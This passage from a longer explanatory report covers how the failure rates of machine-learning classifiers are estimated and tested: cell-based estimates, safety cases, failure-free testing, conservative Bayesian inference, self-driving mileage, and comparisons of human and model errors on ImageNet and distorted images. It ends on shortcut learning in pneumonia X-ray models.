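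For images, the estimates are higher than the test error because the cell method also counts errors on altered images, while a test set contains only the originals. A small change to the pixels can make a network misclassify an image it would otherwise get right. For MNIST, weighting by use lowers the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%, so the network must do better on the more common kinds of digit. The CIFAR-10 images are spread more evenly, and weighting hardly changes the result.

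### Why images are so much harder

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A point in the square has two values, but an MNIST image has 784, one per pixel. Even if engineers divided each pixel's brightness into only two ranges, they would have 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits.

Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each MNIST image into 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image into 16, and defined the cells using those numbers. Even then, they could test only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 estimate would take about 43 hours. They left out the variance for images, so those estimates have no upper bound.

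The method rests on six assumptions:

- The data set is a random sample of the inputs that will occur in use.
- Inputs with different true labels are always at least a certain distance apart, and the data set reveals that distance.
- Every cell smaller than that distance has a single true label.
- The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
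- The errors in the separate estimates are independent of each other.

Zhao and colleagues admit that the first assumption often fails, because people who collect training data usually balance the categories instead of copying the proportions found in use. This assumption is the easiest to relax, since engineers can estimate the profile from unlabelled images collected on site. Zhao and colleagues also concede that independence is hard to justify and that they assume it mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

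The assumption that inputs are evenly spread probably matters most for the image results. It means that every small change to the pixels is equally likely, whereas real images vary because of lighting, movement or a dirty lens. The CIFAR-10 figure of 23.4% is best read as the error rate on images with small random alterations. It would be the failure rate in use only if real images varied in that way.

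The estimates depend heavily on such choices. A longer paper by much the same group, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), tested regions around randomly chosen images from the data set instead of the most probable cells. The estimate for CIFAR-10 rose to 31.5%. For MNIST it fell to 0.047%, nearly 80 times lower than in the first paper and 50 times lower than the network's own test error.

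One possible reason is double counting. If a data set already reflects actual use, common (and presumably easy) kinds of digit appear in it more often, and the longer paper then also weights each image by how common its kind is.

The method may be more useful for comparing networks than for estimating an absolute failure rate. Dong and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network on images deliberately altered to cause errors. Its test error was 16.3%, about twice that of the ordinary network, but its estimated failure rate was only 9.7%, compared with 31.5% for the ordinary network. An engineer who looked only at test scores would choose the ordinary network, which would be the worse choice if the images in use contained such alterations.

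Dong and colleagues also checked the method on a model that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. The model takes only 11 input values, and the method's estimate agreed with the result of simply testing 100,000 random inputs.

### From a failure rate to a safety case

Whether a failure rate of 0.49% is acceptable depends on what happens when the classifier is wrong. Engineers in safety-critical industries address this question in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. British law requires one for nuclear installations.

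Dong and colleagues sketch a safety case for an underwater robot, tested in simulation, that inspects pipelines and cables. They start from the claim that the robot is acceptably safe and break it down into requirements, such as keeping a minimum distance from the cables. Engineers then trace the data through the robot and ask what would happen if each value were late, missing or wrong. For example, a wrong label from the classifier could lead the robot to plan a bad path, come too close to a cable and hit it.

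A fault tree is a diagram that joins these chains of events and assigns a probability to each. Suppose that a collision happens only if the classifier mislabels a cable and a separate acoustic guidance system also fails, and that the guidance system fails in one inspection out of 100. If the cable's owner will tolerate one collision in 100,000 inspections, the classifier may mislabel a cable in at most one inspection out of 1,000. This calculation works only if the two systems fail independently. If the same cluttered stretch of seabed confuses both, collisions will be more common than one in 100,000.

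Engineers use the cell method at the lowest level of the argument, where they have to show that the upper bound on the classifier's failure rate is below the permitted rate. Each step of the method needs its own justification, and each assumption becomes a claim that someone has to defend. This is an advantage over an accuracy figure alone, because a regulator can see which claims have no evidence.

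The example also has large gaps. Dong and colleagues don't develop the argument that the robot locates and tracks objects correctly, or that it detects them in time. They suggest using human divers' performance as the overall safety target, but note that there may not be enough statistics on it.

### How much testing is enough?

The most direct way to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 is to draw n inputs from the operational profile and see whether the classifier gets them all right. If its failure rate is p and the inputs are independent, the probability that it passes is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a classifier with a failure rate of p should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

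(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a classifier fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs, engineers need to test it on 2,995 inputs without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, they need 29,956. The number of inputs needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Even a perfect score on the 10,000 test images of MNIST would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 3,300.

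A classifier's failure rate has to be well below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 10,000 inputs still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995. If engineers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4,740 inputs to support the same claim. If they see a failure, fix it and then count only the successes, the calculation no longer holds.

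The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail about 30 times in a test of 29,956 inputs. The inputs have to be independent too, and 30,000 images from 1,000 patients are not. Running the same images again adds no evidence if the classifier always gives the same answer for the same image.

For an ordinary image classifier, labelling usually takes more effort than computing. If a person needs ten seconds per image, 29,956 labels take about 83 hours, which most companies can afford. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the same person would have to work without a break for about 950 years.

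### Rates too low for testing

Some software does have to meet such targets. As mentioned in the first section, aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

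Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a similar level of reliability by testing. If a system has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years. Even then, testers would expect only one failure, too few for a good estimate.

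They also considered whether engineers could do better by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Based on data from six experimental programs, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fix improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system where total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

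Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception, if testers can supply the inputs much faster than they occur in use. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, about 16 months of testing could show that a system meets the same target if it receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. This applies to some classifiers. For example, a hospital might need a year to produce as many scans as a computer can process in an afternoon, though somebody still has to collect and label them.

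Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in another way. Suppose that an assessor starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 30,000 correct answers in a row, there is only an even chance that the next 30,000 will all be correct. An assessor can be 95% sure of no failures over only about the next 1,580 inputs.

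According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing but notes that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

Assessors usually have an opinion of a system before testing it, based on how the developers worked or how similar systems performed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that such evidence is weaker than it looks. If a development method has produced ten good systems in ten attempts, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that the eleventh will be good is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far below the near-certainty that aviation requires.

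Ordinary Bayesian statistics can combine earlier beliefs with test results, but only if the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which is very hard to justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less. For example, an assessor might state only that the classifier has a 90% chance of meeting its design target. Many sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim being assessed after the test.

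If a is the assessor's confidence before the test, t is the target rate, b is the slightly higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out, and n inputs have produced no failure, then the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than b is at least

a(1 − t)^n / [a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

In this worst case, a good classifier only just meets the target, and a bad one is only just worse than b, which makes it hardest to detect.

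If the target is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the claim is 1 in 1,000, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in the target needs 830 inputs without a failure to reach 95% confidence in the claim, compared with 2,995 in the simple test. With 50% prior confidence, the assessor needs 3,270, which is more than the simple test requires. The comparison is rough because 95% confidence means something slightly different in each method. All of the saving comes from the prior confidence. If the assessor wants to claim the target itself (b = t), a prior confidence of 90% stays at 90% however long the test goes on.

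Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine what happens after a failure. In their example, a monitor in a self-driving car either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or missing a real danger. The monitor runs long enough without a failure for the assessor to reach 95% confidence, and then it fails once.

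If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further successes, but may never regain it if the log also records which of the two kinds of failure it was. The assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that one kind practically never happens in a good monitor. If that kind has just occurred, the monitor can't be a good one, however many successes follow.

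The assessor with the less detailed log therefore reaches the more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors are trying to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad show that this doesn't happen if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure, which requires separate evidence about each. Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret. When the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, somebody has to work out whether one would have happened otherwise.

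Conservative inference reduces the testing needed to support moderate claims about reliability, and it shows which beliefs those claims depend on. Even so, a short test can't support a claim of an extremely low failure rate unless the assessor mostly believed that claim beforehand.

### Miles on the road

Self-driving cars are the best-known example of trying to demonstrate safety through use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the mathematics of failure-free testing to them. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from dividing 3 by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

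Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven about that far. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. This implies roughly 3 such crashes instead of 58. It also reports 357 fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, an 82% reduction, which implies about 78 instead of 435. Crashes that injured pedestrians were reportedly 93% fewer, and those that injured cyclists 86% fewer.

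The difference between 3 and 58 is far too large to be due to chance. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would normally produce seven or eight such crashes over this distance, that rate would still be about 87% below the benchmark. The comparison is this clear partly because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. A comparison of deaths alone would only now be starting to be informative.

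The figures are Waymo's own, and they depend on how well its benchmark matches the streets, hours and weather in which its cars drive. They also reflect the mix of places where the cars have driven, with 92 million of the miles in Phoenix and fewer than 9 million in Atlanta. At the average benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over Atlanta's miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 16% chance of having none, so even a record of no serious crashes in Atlanta would be weak evidence that the cars are safer there.

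The crash figures also don't measure how often Waymo's classifiers are wrong. A car can mislabel a cyclist without crashing, because it may correct the label in the next camera frame or slow down when another sensor detects an obstacle. The crash record is evidence about the whole vehicle, which is what passengers care about, but an engineer couldn't use it to justify putting the same classifier in a different car.

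### When earlier evidence expires

Strictly speaking, the result of a failure-free test applies only to the version that passed it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one might be. In their view, the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. The problem is worse for neural networks, because retraining usually changes all the weights, which also changes predictions unrelated to the fault.

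Engineers can save some of the earlier evidence if they run both versions on the same inputs. Wherever the two agree, the new version is wrong only if the old one was. This means that

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs on which the versions disagree and the new one is wrong

Suppose testing has shown that the old version's failure rate is below 0.1%, and the new version disagrees with it on 200 of 100,000 unlabelled images from actual use. People then have to label only those 200 images. If the new version is wrong on 50 of them, those errors add about 0.05 percentage points to the 0.1% limit, so the new version's failure rate is below roughly 0.15%.

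Salako and Muhammad mention related work that extends conservative Bayesian inference to vehicles that change between versions. An assessor can then count an older version's record towards a newer one, but only if there is good reason to believe that the change was an improvement.

A classifier's failure rate can also change without any change to the classifier. If the outpatient clinic in the earlier example buys more portable machines, and bedside images rise from 5% to 30% of the total, the failure rate rises from 1.35% to 3.1%. This kind of distribution shift is fairly easy to handle because the error rates for the two kinds of image are still valid, so the clinic can put the new shares into the formula.

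A new kind of input is a more serious problem. If a new scanner produces 1% of the clinic's images and the earlier tests included none of them, those tests can't rule out that the classifier gets them all wrong. Its failure rate could be 1% or more, even if it has passed a million tests on images from the old machines.

People who use a language model through another company's service may not even know which version they are using. Zhao points out that the system under test includes the model, the hidden instructions, the filters, the documents the model can search and the software that routes each request. A change to any of these can invalidate the evidence. A change in who or what grades the answers can also invalidate it, because the measured failure rate may change even if the service stays the same.

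Zhao therefore proposes that every reliability claim should specify the version, users and conditions it covers, and which changes would require a new assessment. For example, a company with a customer-support system for billing disputes would accept a version only if it could be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice about a bill. By the formula for failure-free testing, 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough. The company could repeat a test of that size after every major update, although Zhao acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the full approach on a real service.

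## Does a model with human accuracy make human errors?

In vision, where researchers have tested the question most thoroughly, networks with human accuracy mostly don't make human errors. Networks now match or beat people on many image tests, but they make a large share of their mistakes on different images. People often judge a classifier's failure rate by comparing it with their own, but even if a network and a person each mislabel 5% of a set of images, the network may fail where the person would not.

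### The ImageNet comparison

The claim that networks had passed people began with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In its competition, a program could name five categories for each photograph and got credit if the official label was among them. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, measured human performance the same way. The 5.1% error rate that became the human benchmark came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second person, who labelled 258 images, had an error rate of 12.0%, against GoogLeNet's 5.8%, so the network would already have won by a wide margin if that person had been the benchmark.

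*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error below the human rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, and described it as the first published case of a program beating people on this test. It also warned that the result didn't make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general. The human annotator used a screen that showed 13 example photographs beside each category name. Even so, most of the human errors came from confusing similar categories or not knowing that a category existed. ImageNet has 118 categories of dog, so a person can recognise a dog and still choose the wrong category.

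Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) compared people and models more carefully in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, beginning with a change to the scoring. About a fifth of the images have more than one valid label. For example, a photograph of a desk may also show a screen and a coffee mug. Accepting only the official label penalises correct answers, but allowing five guesses makes some images too easy, since ImageNet has five categories of turtle and a model can name them all. Three of the researchers therefore checked 182,597 predictions from 72 models by hand, and the team scored one guess per image, accepting any valid label.

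Five of the researchers trained with 3,000 practice images and a 400-page guide to the categories, and consulted a dog show judge about the hardest breeds. Each then labelled 1,000 images from the original test set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer set that some of them had helped collect by closely following the original procedure. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for three models and two of the five people.

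| | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Most accurate person on the original images | 97.3 | 96.5 |

The best model was about as accurate as the people on the original images, but slightly less accurate than even the least accurate person on the new ones. Every model's accuracy fell by between 5 and 8 points, even though one of them, FixRes, was trained on a billion Instagram pictures. No person's accuracy changed by more than 1 point.

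People and models also made their mistakes on different categories of images. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person was right more than 99% of the time on both sets of images, compared with 95% and 89% for the best model. The people made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs.

The five were not typical, since they had designed the study and three of them had seen the test images while checking labels. Those three did not look at the images for six months before training began, and the other two, who had never seen them, did just as well.

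*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) scored newer models on the same 1,000 original images, and one, ViT-3B, beat the best person by 97.8% to 97.4%, a difference of four images. The person still did better on objects (99.0% to 98.1%) but worse on living things (95.4% to 97.4%). Human reviewers also examined the top models' remaining mistakes on ImageNet. Nearly half were valid answers that the answer key had missed, but the reviewers found about 40% of the mistakes obviously wrong.

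### Counting shared errors

Accuracy by category gives only a rough idea of whether two classifiers fail on the same things. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed comparing them image by image, with a measure they call error consistency. It uses a statistic named Cohen's kappa, which psychologists and doctors already used to measure agreement between two people:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

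Two classifiers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two classifiers each get 90 of 100 images right and share three errors. Each then has seven errors of its own, which leaves 83 images that both get right. They agree on those 83 and on the three shared errors, so the observed agreement is 0.86. The agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82, which gives κ = 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. κ would be −0.11 if they shared no errors, 0 if they shared one (the number expected by chance), and 1 if they shared all ten.

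The measure ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a network labels it a clock, the measure counts them as agreeing because both are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that a high κ doesn't prove that two classifiers work in the same way, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods. But two classifiers that use the same method should fail on the same images, so a κ near zero is good evidence that their methods differ.

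Calculated from the counts that Russakovsky and colleagues published, κ for the original ImageNet comparison is about 0.30. The first annotator and GoogLeNet were both wrong on 30 of the 1,500 images, compared with about five expected by chance. Incorrect labels probably account for some of this agreement. If the official label is wrong, a person and a network that both answer correctly are both counted as wrong, which raises κ.

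People and networks make too few errors on clear photographs for a good comparison, so Geirhos and colleagues mostly used altered images. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The researchers gave the same pictures to 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet.

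On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. CORnet-S, which was modelled on the primate visual system, made errors no more like people's than ResNet-50 did. Its errors were much closer to ResNet-50's, with a κ of 0.71. The errors of AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, were slightly closer to people's than either network's, with a κ of 0.08.

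Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to make errors more like those of humans on silhouettes, but less like them on ordinary photographs. On line drawings and conflicting pictures, accuracy was unrelated to how human-like the errors were.

The networks agreed with each other more than people did. The highest κ, 0.79, was between two networks with quite different designs. This supports the earlier doubt that employers could protect applicants by using different models.

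### How much κ can show

In 2021 Geirhos and a larger group extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered image. The gap between people and models had narrowed, but people's errors still matched other people's errors better than any model's errors did. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these results and found several problems with how researchers had been using κ.

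Error consistency (κ) still depends on accuracy, although its formula is meant to correct for it. If one classifier makes no mistakes, κ is 0 however the other performs, and if neither makes any, κ is undefined. Two classifiers with different accuracies can't reach a κ of 1 either. In the silhouette test of 2020, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. Even if a network at 54% were right only on images that a person at 75% also got right, κ would be only 0.56. A low κ can therefore mean that a model is much more or less accurate than people, or that it fails on different images.

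κ is also noisy. In the example with 100 images, one more shared error would raise it from 0.22 to 0.33, and one fewer would lower it to 0.11. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly as large as the gap between people and models in the 2021 study. Many experiments had used fewer images, and several papers had reported κ without any interval.

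When Klein and colleagues calculated intervals for the 52 models, each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten except the leader could have been second. Claims that one network sees more like a person than another are therefore often weakly supported. The broader finding still held, because people agreed with each other clearly more than models agreed with people. Klein and colleagues recommend that experiments use at least 1,000 images per classifier, hard enough that accuracy is around 75%.

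They also suggest a more concrete way to read κ, in which the second classifier copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the images and works independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. In the worked example, the second classifier would copy 22% of the results. It would copy about 2.2 of the first one's ten errors and get a tenth of the other 7.8 images wrong by chance, for a total of about three shared errors. The copying is hypothetical, but "equivalent to copying 22% of the results" is easier to grasp than "0.22". When the accuracies differ, κ also reflects that difference, so it no longer equals the copied share.

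### Distortions that models handle better than people

The networks of 2020 were usually worse than people at recognising altered images, which could have explained some of the mismatch in errors. Newer models are often better. They train on huge collections of web pictures, many of them already blurred or grainy, so the older tests no longer show how models handle unfamiliar distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that rarely occur online. It tested 58 specialised vision models, two general chatbots and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table gives the highest accuracy, in per cent, reported for a person and for a model on each distortion.

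| Distortion | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small photographs | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Picture redrawn in vertical lines | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Digital glitches | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Checkerboard of bright and dark squares | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Overlaid patches from other photographs | 35.7 | 53.4 |

Models and people performed about equally well on the first three distortions, and the best models performed much better on the other three. The comparison somewhat favours the models because it is between the best of dozens of models and the best of about six people for each distortion, but this advantage is too small to explain the largest gaps.

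More accurate models did not make errors that were more human-like. Li and colleagues report that κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 (elsewhere they give 0 to 0.4), about the same as for older models. They suspect that models do well on the pictures covered with patches by using the background that is still visible. At the strongest setting, the patches hide about 92% of the object, so a person looking for it sees very little of it.

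The experiment can't show how far the models fall short of the agreement between people, because each person saw different pictures, so no two people's errors could be compared. The large differences in accuracy also limit how high κ could be.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reused the 2021 pictures, each of which several people had judged. They argue that earlier studies mixed easy images with ones people couldn't recognise. The same setting may be mild for blur but make a picture unrecognisable with another distortion, so they sorted the distortions by how much each one lowered human accuracy. In the hardest group, people did no better than guessing, and their errors had little in common. The researchers left these pictures out of the comparison because they can't be used to tell whether a model fails like a person.

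Which models erred most like people depended on how distorted the pictures were. On moderately distorted pictures, convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters, were closer to people than vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare them with each other. On severely distorted pictures, vision transformers were closer. Models trained on images together with text did well at both levels. Xu and colleagues also measured how often two classifiers gave the *same* wrong answer, which κ ignores. Some models came close to people on this measure when the distortion was moderate, presumably because a distorted picture can suggest the same wrong object to both models and people. But taking both measures together, no model came near the agreement between people.

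Some of the remaining gap may arise because people viewed the 2021 pictures for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in much fine detail, while the models received every pixel. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before giving them to an already trained model. Blurring raised the model's κ with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between people, but lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

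The researchers chose the amount of blur that gave the highest κ on these same pictures, which may have inflated the result. But a filter based on separate measurements of human eyesight gave almost as high a κ (0.365). Accuracy may also explain part of the improvement, since 72% was exactly the people's average.

This experiment also shows that a developer can't maximise both accuracy and resemblance to people on a test where people often fail. By definition, a model that gets everything right has a κ of 0 with people. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest κ any classifier could reach on these pictures is 0.67, and that it would have to get about a third of them wrong to reach it.

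### Images built to make models disagree

All of these tests start from photographs of real things. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, instead used computer-generated pictures. They tested four networks trained to be robust to small changes in the pixels. An image generator produced candidate pictures, and a search program adjusted them until two of the networks assigned different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each.

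The pictures look odd, but people mostly agreed about them. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. The four networks matched people's answers 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Their agreement stayed near chance even for pictures on which all ten people agreed.

The average of 50% is less striking than it sounds because it follows from the design. Whenever two networks give opposite answers to a question with two options, exactly one matches the person's answer. The experiment could have found that one of the four networks usually matched people's answers when it differed from another network, but none did.

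A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with better scores on standard robustness tests did not agree with people any more often. Training a network to ignore tiny changes in a photograph evidently doesn't teach it to tell a lion from a race car the way people do in pictures unlike any photograph.

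### Questions that only people or only models get wrong

Current models mostly answer questions about images instead of picking from a fixed list of categories. Developers still compare them with people, but often don't say how the people were tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced visual question-answering tests. About half gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the human participants.

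One study measured how much test conditions affect human accuracy by giving people 960 questions about images, drawn from ten existing tests, under four conditions. The image appeared either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person wanted, and the question came either only after the image or both before and after it. Each question had two possible answers. Human accuracy ranged from 66.9% for people who saw the image briefly and the question only afterwards to 81.0% for people who knew the question beforehand and had unlimited time. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but just six beat those in the best condition. Whether a model counts as better than humans can therefore depend on how the people were tested, which most reports don't mention.

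Each model, including the weakest, correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people in the best human condition got wrong. For the 11 strongest models that read the image and the question together, about three quarters of these questions came from three tests that made up less than a third of all questions. Some of those tests ask about small details in large photographs, which people may not have been able to see on an ordinary screen without zooming in. People scored 60.6% on one of them, although its creators had reported a human score of 98.95%. People's errors on these questions therefore reflect the limits of the screen at least as much as those of human vision.

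In the other direction, a single model missed as many as 353 questions, but different models tended to miss different ones. Of the 518 questions that people got right in the best condition, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 strong models. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%, well above the people. Agreement between a model's errors and people's errors peaked at a κ of about 0.4, while one person's agreement with the majority of the others reached 0.63. Humanity's First Exam, described earlier, also found that people and models struggle with different kinds of question.

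### Are human-like errors desirable?

The main argument for human-like errors, made by Xu and colleagues, is that they make a model more predictable and easier to trust. Drivers see poorly in fog, so they expect a camera to work poorly there too, and they slow down. They have no reason to slow down on a clear day, when the camera might make an error that no person would.

This advantage has limits, because one person's errors only moderately predict another's. On the 2021 pictures, people were wrong 28% of the time. Under the copying interpretation, if one person gets a picture wrong, another person has a roughly 59% chance of getting it wrong too. That chance is about 55% for the model with blurred pictures, and would be 28% for a classifier with the same accuracy and independent errors.

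On the other hand, a network may be more useful as a second opinion if its errors differ from a person's. Geirhos and colleagues note that combining several classifiers works best when their errors are independent, and the same should apply to a person working with a network. Suppose two readers examine every scan, each is right 90% of the time, and an expert settles every disagreement correctly. The only errors left are those that both readers make. The table shows what would happen if pairs of readers had the same κ as in the 2020 experiments. Those experiments used altered pictures of everyday objects, so the figures are only an illustration.

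| Two readers | κ | Scans both get wrong | Scans the expert has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar networks | 0.79 | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| A person and a network | 0.07 | 1.6% | 16.8% |

Adding a second, similar network barely lowers a single reader's 10% error rate. A person and a network together miss far fewer cases than two people do, because the person and the network fail on different scans. But this pairing gives the expert more work, and the expert must also judge correctly.

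Whether it is better for a model to make human errors therefore depends on how people check its work. Someone who reads every case independently will usually catch errors that no person would make, but someone who checks only the cases that look difficult may miss them. Reviewers found about 40% of the top models' ImageNet mistakes obviously wrong, but they were looking at every mistake. Someone who checked only the photographs that look hard would skip many of those images.

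## How are systematic errors found and explained?

A systematic error recurs whenever an input has a certain feature, such as coming from a particular hospital. The inputs that share the feature form a slice. Engineers can work around such errors once they know which inputs are affected, as with classifier A in the first section, so finding the slice is usually the hard part. To find it, they can check groups they name in advance, use software to look for clusters of mistakes, or ask experts to review every mistake.

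### How an average hides a bad slice

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of all inputs wrong, but gets 40% wrong in a slice that makes up 2% of the inputs. The slice accounts for 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 percentage points, of the total error. If engineers lowered the slice's error rate to that of the other inputs, the total would fall only from 5% to 4.3%. In a random test of 1,000 inputs, chance alone moves the measured error by about 0.7 points, so the improvement might not show up in the test.

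On that test, the classifier would make 50 mistakes, including about eight on the roughly 20 inputs from the slice. An engineer who didn't suspect the slice would see only the 50 mistakes. One who did could pick out the 20 inputs, and eight failures among them would be strong evidence of a problem, although the 95% confidence interval for the slice's error rate would run from about 19% to 64%.

### Shortcuts that pass the test

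Many systematic errors come from shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines these as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

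At least three rules fit those training pictures. A network could tell moons from stars by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would choose shape, but nothing in the data favours it over the other two.

The usual split into training and test images can expose a network that has only fitted the peculiarities of its training images. It can't expose a shortcut, because both sets come from the same source and the shortcut works on both. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them will pass any test where the cows stand on grass, but fail on a cow on a beach. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because most cows do stand on grass.

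To expose a shortcut, testers have to change the feature the network relies on and leave the rest alone. A network that tells stars from moons by counting white pixels would fail as soon as testers varied the size of the shapes, but they would first have to think of varying size.

### Two failures in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new images from the same two institutions, it had an AUC of 0.931, meaning it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it 93% of the time. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the AUC fell to 0.815.

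Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. In the pooled test set, images with pneumonia therefore usually came from Mount Sinai and those without it usually came from the NIH, so a network could usually rank an image with pneumonia above one without it just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks can easily learn this rule, since one trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions.

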